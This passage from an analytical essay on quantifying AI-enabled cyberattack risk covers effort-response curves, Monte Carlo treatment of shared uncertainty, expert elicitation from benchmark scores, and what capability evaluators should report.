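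The NRC distinguishes this correlation from a common cause, such as a single fault that disables several pumps, and requires analysts to include both. Attacks can also fail from a common cause. If a company fixes the software flaw that 20 actors rely on, all their campaigns end at once. A simulation has to include that possibility separately, even if it draws the AI model's success rate correctly.

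The general rule is to draw each quantity as often as it would really take a new value. For AI misuse, the simulation could work like this:

1. Draw one effort-response curve from the range that the evidence allows. This fixes m, β and any ceiling for the whole simulated world.
2. Draw the number of actors and each actor's budget. If cheap attacks attract more people, the number should depend on m.
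3. For each actor, use S(e) to decide at random whether the attack succeeds, and add up the harm.
4. Start again with a new curve, and repeat thousands of times.

The general method is called two-dimensional or second-order Monte Carlo. *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017) describes it as sampling the uncertain parameters first and then a population that shares them. Chance produces the spread within each simulated population, while uncertainty about the parameters produces the differences between populations.

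Murray and colleagues use a simpler version. They draw the uncertain parameters once per round, taking all of them from the same expert, but don't simulate which attacks then succeed. They therefore get a range of estimates for the expected annual harm, not for the harm in an actual year. The two can be very different when attacks are rare and severe. If the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 a year, most years have none and an occasional year has one. Murray and colleagues list the two-level calculation as a possible extension.

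### Splitting the spread

A fragility curve keeps chance and ignorance apart by dividing β into two parts. Salmon and Whittaker give the rule for combining them:

β = √(β_R² + β_U²)

Suppose that β_R is 0.6 × ln 10 and β_U is 0.8 × ln 10. The combined β is then ln 10, as in the example with three budgets, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With a best estimate of $10,000 for m, a randomly chosen actor still has a 7.5% chance of success. But part of the spread is now uncertainty about m, which all the actors share. For 20 actors, the results are:

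| Outcome | All of the spread is chance | Part of the spread is shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds | 21% | 37% |
| At least one succeeds | 79% | 63% |
| Six or more succeed | 0.3% | 4% |

The columns have the same average, but six or more successes are about 15 times as likely with shared uncertainty. That outcome may matter most if hospitals or emergency services can handle a few attacks at once but not many.

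Earthquake engineers also use the two parts of β to calculate a cautious limit, the ground motion at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about 5%. The equivalent for an attack is m × exp(−1.65β_R − 1.65β_U), or about $50 in this example. An evaluator could then report 95% confidence that someone who spends $50 or less has at most about a 5% chance of success. A developer may find this more useful than a report that the AI model lacks the capability, because it includes a budget, a chance of success and a confidence level.

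### What actors share

An elicitation gap is probably the most important shared uncertainty. If testers missed a method that makes an AI model much more capable, their estimates will be too low for every actor who might discover it, and may be too low for other tasks as well. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues call under-elicitation a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk and expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter, but their own calculations assume the test results are accurate.

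The NRC's 2009 guidance distinguishes uncertainty about a parameter from uncertainty about which model to use and about what the model leaves out. All three apply to an effort-response curve, because evaluators may not know m, may not know whether the lognormal form is right, and may have overlooked a way of carrying out the attack. An analyst can include the first two by sampling the curve's shape and the value of m at the start of each simulated world. Overlooked attacks are harder to include because an analyst can't sample possibilities they haven't thought of.

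Some uncertain quantities, such as an actor's skill or the strength of its target's defences, differ between actors. A simulation should draw these separately for each actor, or it will exaggerate how much the actors succeed and fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues asked whether many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. If every dollar has the same independent chance of producing a breach, only the total spent matters. With the lognormal curve and m at $10,000, the answer depends on what the attackers have in common. One attacker with $10,000 has a 50% chance of success. If a hundred attackers have $100 each and their results are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they all use the same AI model and it gives them the same ideas in the same order, the chance that any of them succeeds could be little better than the 2.3% that each has alone.

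### When a yes-or-no input is enough

A yes-or-no input works well if nearly all the actors are on flat parts of the curve. "Yes" is a good approximation for attackers with at least a few thousand dollars and a target like the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6.2 Astra took over cheaply in every completed run. A modeler could also reasonably enter "no" for a task that would probably take $10 billion if nobody who might attempt it has more than $1 million. With β at ln 10, the chance of success at $1 million would be about 0.003%.

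How far a budget must be from m for a flat answer to be safe depends on β. When β is ln 10, an actor with a budget of one hundredth of m still has a 2.3% chance of success, which may be far too high if a success could kill thousands of people. When β is ln 2, the same actor's chance is less than one in a billion. A flat answer is therefore safer for tasks where success depends sharply on effort.

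A yes-or-no input can also be enough when every plausible curve leads to the same decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth adding whenever the average chance of success exceeds 1%, and the plausible curves give averages from 5% to 40%. A better estimate wouldn't change what the developer should do. In its later guidance, the NRC similarly accepts single-figure estimates for some less detailed analyses if shared uncertainty doesn't affect the important accident sequences.

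When nobody knows whether an AI model can do a task, a yes-or-no input may even be better than an average success rate, if the analyst assigns a probability to "yes" and draws the answer once per simulated world. In the example with 20 actors, a 10% probability of "yes" gives a 10% chance of at least one success, which is almost exactly right. Applying the average rate of 1% independently to each attempt gives nearly 100%.

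The approximation fails when many actors have budgets near m, or when the analyst wants to compare two AI models or two safeguards that would get the same answer. In the example with three budgets, a safeguard that raised m from $1,000 to $10,000 would prevent two-thirds of the successes, but a test with a $10,000 budget and a 50% pass mark would give "yes" with or without the safeguard.

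## Can such a curve be estimated from the evidence available?

To draw an effort-response curve, an analyst needs values for m, the effort that gives a 50% chance of success, and β, which sets the curve's steepness. Tests can supply a first estimate of both, but most of the uncertainty comes from judging how those estimates apply to a real attack.

### From test results to a curve

The analyst starts by choosing one step of an attack and one kind of actor. Suppose the step is taking over a small company's network, and the actor is a lone criminal with $3,000, a month and some hacking experience. The analyst also has to decide what access the criminal starts with and what counts as success.

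An evaluator then builds 40 simulated networks of this kind and gives an AI agent up to $1,000 of computing for each, to spend on one long run or several short ones. The agent takes over one network (2.5%) for $10 or less, six (15%) for $100 or less and 20 (50%) for $1,000 or less. A lognormal curve with m at $1,000 and β at ln 10 fits these results well, giving 2.3%, 15.9% and 50%.

One round of testing at the highest budget can give all three points, because the evaluator can check how much the agent had spent when it took over each network. *Beyond Success Rate* uses this method, replaying finished runs as if each had a limit of $0.80. The method assumes that an agent with $10 would act the same as an agent spending the first $10 of $1,000, which may be false if the agent knows its budget.

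Next, the evaluator allows for ability that their tests missed. Suppose they think someone else's scaffold might do the same work with as little as a tenth of the effort. This allowance can only lower the estimate of the effort needed. Earlier elicitation work gives some guidance on how large the allowance should be. If the last month of work on the scaffold halved the effort needed, large improvements probably remain, but if it achieved nothing, they are less likely.

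Finally, the evaluator adjusts for differences between the test and real conditions. AISI says that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. Suppose specialists judge that a real network would take 3 to 30 times as much effort. They can draw on records of past attacks and on trials with people, such as the cyberattack trial described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

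| Step | What it rests on | Value of m afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the attack step and actor | Judgement, informed by past attacks | – |
| Test at several budgets and fit a curve | Data, plus an assumed shape | $1,000 (95% range about $390 to $2,600) |
| Allow for missed ability | Mostly judgement | $100 to $1,000 |
| Adjust for real conditions | Mostly judgement | $300 to $30,000 |

(The last two rows leave out sampling error, and the range in the second row treats β as known.)

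The criminal with $3,000 has an 84% chance of success if m is $300 and a 16% chance if m is $30,000. These are extremes, and a simulation would give more weight to the values in between. Still, the tests alone left m uncertain by a factor of 2.6 in either direction, and the two judgements raise that to a factor of 10. The example also assumes 40 realistic networks. Few evaluators will have that many, since AISI and its partner took five months to prepare a single one, Zero Energy.

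### From a benchmark score to a probability

Published risk models mostly skip this procedure and rely on experts to estimate a probability straight from a test score. Murray and colleagues, at the research group SaferAI, would prefer to calculate risk directly from capability, but nobody has the data, so they ask experts for separate estimates at five levels of capability.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the idea in a pilot study, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The study covered one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and installs malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five of the hacking tasks in Cybench and asked, for each task, how likely the group would be to succeed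 if that were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood it. The other five worked in two separate groups, discussed each task and then gave these final estimates:

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
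| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the hardest tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than an isolated exercise, and that few criminals knew how to use a model well. A study with only one of these groups would have reported either about 72% or about 38%, with a misleadingly small spread.

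The experts also asked whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, and whether it needed one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues noticed that different experts assumed different answers, so some of the spread may come from experts picturing models with very different success rates.

In their later models of nine cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues define the capability input as the hardest task that an AI agent can complete in a single attempt. The available results didn't quite fit this definition. One of their two tests was BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best agent they knew of, built on OpenAI's o3, had found five of the flaws, but it was given three attempts at each. An agent with a 30% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt would find it within three attempts 66% of the time.

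The researchers had ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the agent solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To turn these successes into a single level, they added the ranks to get 113. They then added ranks from 1 upward and stopped at task 14, because including task 15 would have taken the total past 113 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). The risk model therefore treats the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, though it had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder ones. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

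One of the nine models covers a ransomware gang of about ten people, with about $1 million, that attacks small companies. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for it, but the detailed figures in the paper come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. With AI at the level of task 14, the gang's estimated chance of getting into a company's network was most likely about 66%, with a 90% range from 18% to 93%. The estimated chance that the whole attack would succeed ranged from 0.4% to 15%.

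The resulting estimate of annual harm ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. That value would rise to $196 million if the AI could solve essentially every task in both tests. The uncertainty in either estimate is far larger than the difference between them. The comparison may still be more reliable than either estimate, because some doubtful assumptions, such as how much a victim loses, affect both.

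The estimates also depend on who makes them. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans predicted a much larger increase in harm from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human estimates also had flaws. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

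SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says the group uses simulated experts because getting human estimates for one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines more systematically whether panels of language models can replace human panels.

### A capability input that includes effort

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) define capability as something much closer to a point on an effort-response curve. They study worms, malicious programs that spread between computers without further help, and focus on those that destroy or encrypt data. The main obstacle to making one is finding an unusually powerful exploit. In their scenario, AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time effort.

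This input specifies the actor, the effort and the share who succeed. Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters answered each round of a survey. Combining their answers in a risk model produced an estimate that the capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm attack. When asked directly about total risk, respondents gave answers implying that the capability would increase it about three to five times.

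A single point still doesn't determine the rest of the curve. Lognormal curves with β at ln 10 and at ln 2 can both pass through 25% at three months. If 10,000 such hackers each tried for only one week, about 370 of them (3.7%) would succeed with β at ln 10, but almost certainly none would with β at ln 2. A second point, such as the share who succeed within a week, would help to tell the curves apart.

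### Where the curve can go wrong

A curve is least reliable beyond the budgets the evaluator tested. In the example with 40 networks, suppose that 40% of all such networks have no weakness the agent could ever exploit. A curve that levels off at 60% can give 2%, 19% and 48% at the three tested budgets, which fits the results almost as well as the original curve. But it predicts 59% success at $10,000 and 60% at $100,000, while the original predicts 84% and 98%.

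Test results suggest that a model's success can either keep rising with effort or level off. On AISI's simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the budget limit. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), however, a much larger token budget hardly improved one model's results on Cybench, though the limit may lie in the scaffold rather than the model. Tests also give an evaluator little information when models nearly always succeed, as the best models did on AISI's longest hacking tasks.

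Measuring effort in dollars is also a problem because money can't always buy what an attacker lacks. An attacker with a stolen password that expires tomorrow can't use an agent that needs 42 hours, even if the run costs only $429. In the ransomware study, some experts argued that the hardest part of joining an established gang isn't technical, and mentioned one gang that demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Halstead and Righetti use categories of attacker that each specify staff, time, money and existing infrastructure. An analyst could draw a separate curve for each category, holding the deadline and skill level fixed. This needs more data, but it avoids treating a rich novice like a team of professionals.

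Defenders can also change the curve after the evaluator has measured it, by fixing the flaws that attackers use or by spending more on security once attacks become costly. SaferAI lists the assumption that defences stay the same among the main weaknesses of its models. AI may help defenders too, although *Beyond Success Rate* found that extra spending improved agents' results on offensive tasks more than on defensive ones. Most respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected that giving trusted defenders a model four months early would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months was long enough. An analyst can represent such a policy with one curve for the day of release and another for a few months later.

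Even if defences stay the same, the curve will move as prices fall and scaffolds improve. If the effort needed for an attack halves every four months, an m of $10,000 will be $1,250 a year later. Forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the worm survey, the median expert expected the 25% capability in 2031 and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative, because Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. A published curve therefore needs re-estimating whenever a much better model or scaffold appears.

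### Is the precision false?

Critics can reasonably object that a fitted curve makes guesses look like measurements. A reader who sees "7.5%" may not realise that it depends on a factor of 30 that somebody estimated informally. The more assumptions a calculation contains, the more chances a company has to choose ones that give a convenient answer.

A commenter on SaferAI's article argues that if experts agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and an organiser who combines them using their own model hides that disagreement. The commenter would rather ask experts about the total directly, so that they can consider things the model omits, such as many attackers adopting a profitable method. SaferAI replies that narrow questions make it more likely that all the experts are picturing the same attack, and that a detailed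 model shows where the risk comes from. It hopes to use both approaches in future. Halstead and Righetti already use both, which is probably the best safeguard available, because a large gap between the two answers would show that something was wrong.

SaferAI also points to nuclear power. The first study to calculate the risk of reactor accidents systematically, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with faults of that kind. The example shows that a risk model can be useful even when its figures are poor. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its own models of AI risk with real attacks, though, so the example doesn't establish that they are useful.

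A yes-or-no input depends on the uncertain assumptions too. Suppose the evaluator in the example had set a pass mark of 50% with a $1,000 budget. The agent took over exactly 20 of 40 networks, so one fewer would have changed the answer from "yes" to "no". Anyone who relied on that answer would be assuming that $1,000 was the right budget, and that missed ability and real defences either didn't matter or cancelled out. Because they would never have to state these assumptions, nobody could challenge them.

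A developer can judge whether the curve is good enough by checking which decisions would change across its plausible range. For the criminal with $3,000, the chance of success was between 16% and 84%. If extra monitoring is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds 5%, the developer should add it, whichever curve is right. If withholding the model is worthwhile only above 50%, the evidence doesn't show whether to withhold it. Testing another 40 networks would hardly help, because most of the range comes from the two judgements, but a test against a real security team might help a great deal.

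The same check works on the malware estimates. Group B's 38% is 13 percentage points above the rate without AI, and Group A's estimates are 45 to 50 points above it. If an increase of 10 points is enough to justify a safeguard, it is worth adding under either group's estimates. If it takes an increase of 30 points, the decision depends on which group is right about how well exercises predict real malware development.

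The objection is therefore a good reason not to publish a single curve or percentage, but a much weaker reason to return to a yes-or-no answer, which omits both the estimate and the range.

### What evaluators should publish

Risk modelers often have to guess at results that an evaluator already has. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall Cybench score, which was 55% on 37 tasks. They assumed that the model would have failed the five tasks it didn't attempt, and treated it as able to solve roughly the easiest half of the full set. Anthropic had also published averages for three levels of difficulty, including about 14% for the hardest, but that average doesn't show whether the model occasionally solves every hard task or always solves the same few. A count of successes for each task would largely settle this.

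Besides success at different budgets, McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report how they ran each test, and to compare models over the same range of budgets. For an effort-response curve, a report on a test would need to include:

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attempts and successes for each task | Separates tasks the model sometimes solves from those it always or never solves |
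| The budget limit, and the amount spent at each success | Gives the curve for every smaller budget |
| Tokens, prices and elapsed time | Lets others update the cost and apply a deadline |
| Prompts, tools, scaffold, further training and any safeguards switched off | Shows what an attacker would have to reproduce |
| Gains from the latest round of elicitation | Helps others judge how much ability the test missed |
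| Human help, including the helper's skill and hours | Prevents people from crediting the model with the operator's work |
| Starting access and active defences | Gives a basis for adjusting to real targets |
| How each failed run ended | Separates inability from refusals, budget limits and technical faults |

Human help is easy to leave out of an estimate of effort because it can look like ordinary preparation. The computing cost of Heelan's tests with o3, for instance, did not include Heelan's own time and skill. The curve for an attacker without that skill would be different.

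Publishing the full prompts and scaffold might help attackers, so evaluators could share those only with regulators and trusted researchers. They can publish the counts, budgets and costs under neutral task names, without describing how to carry out any attack.
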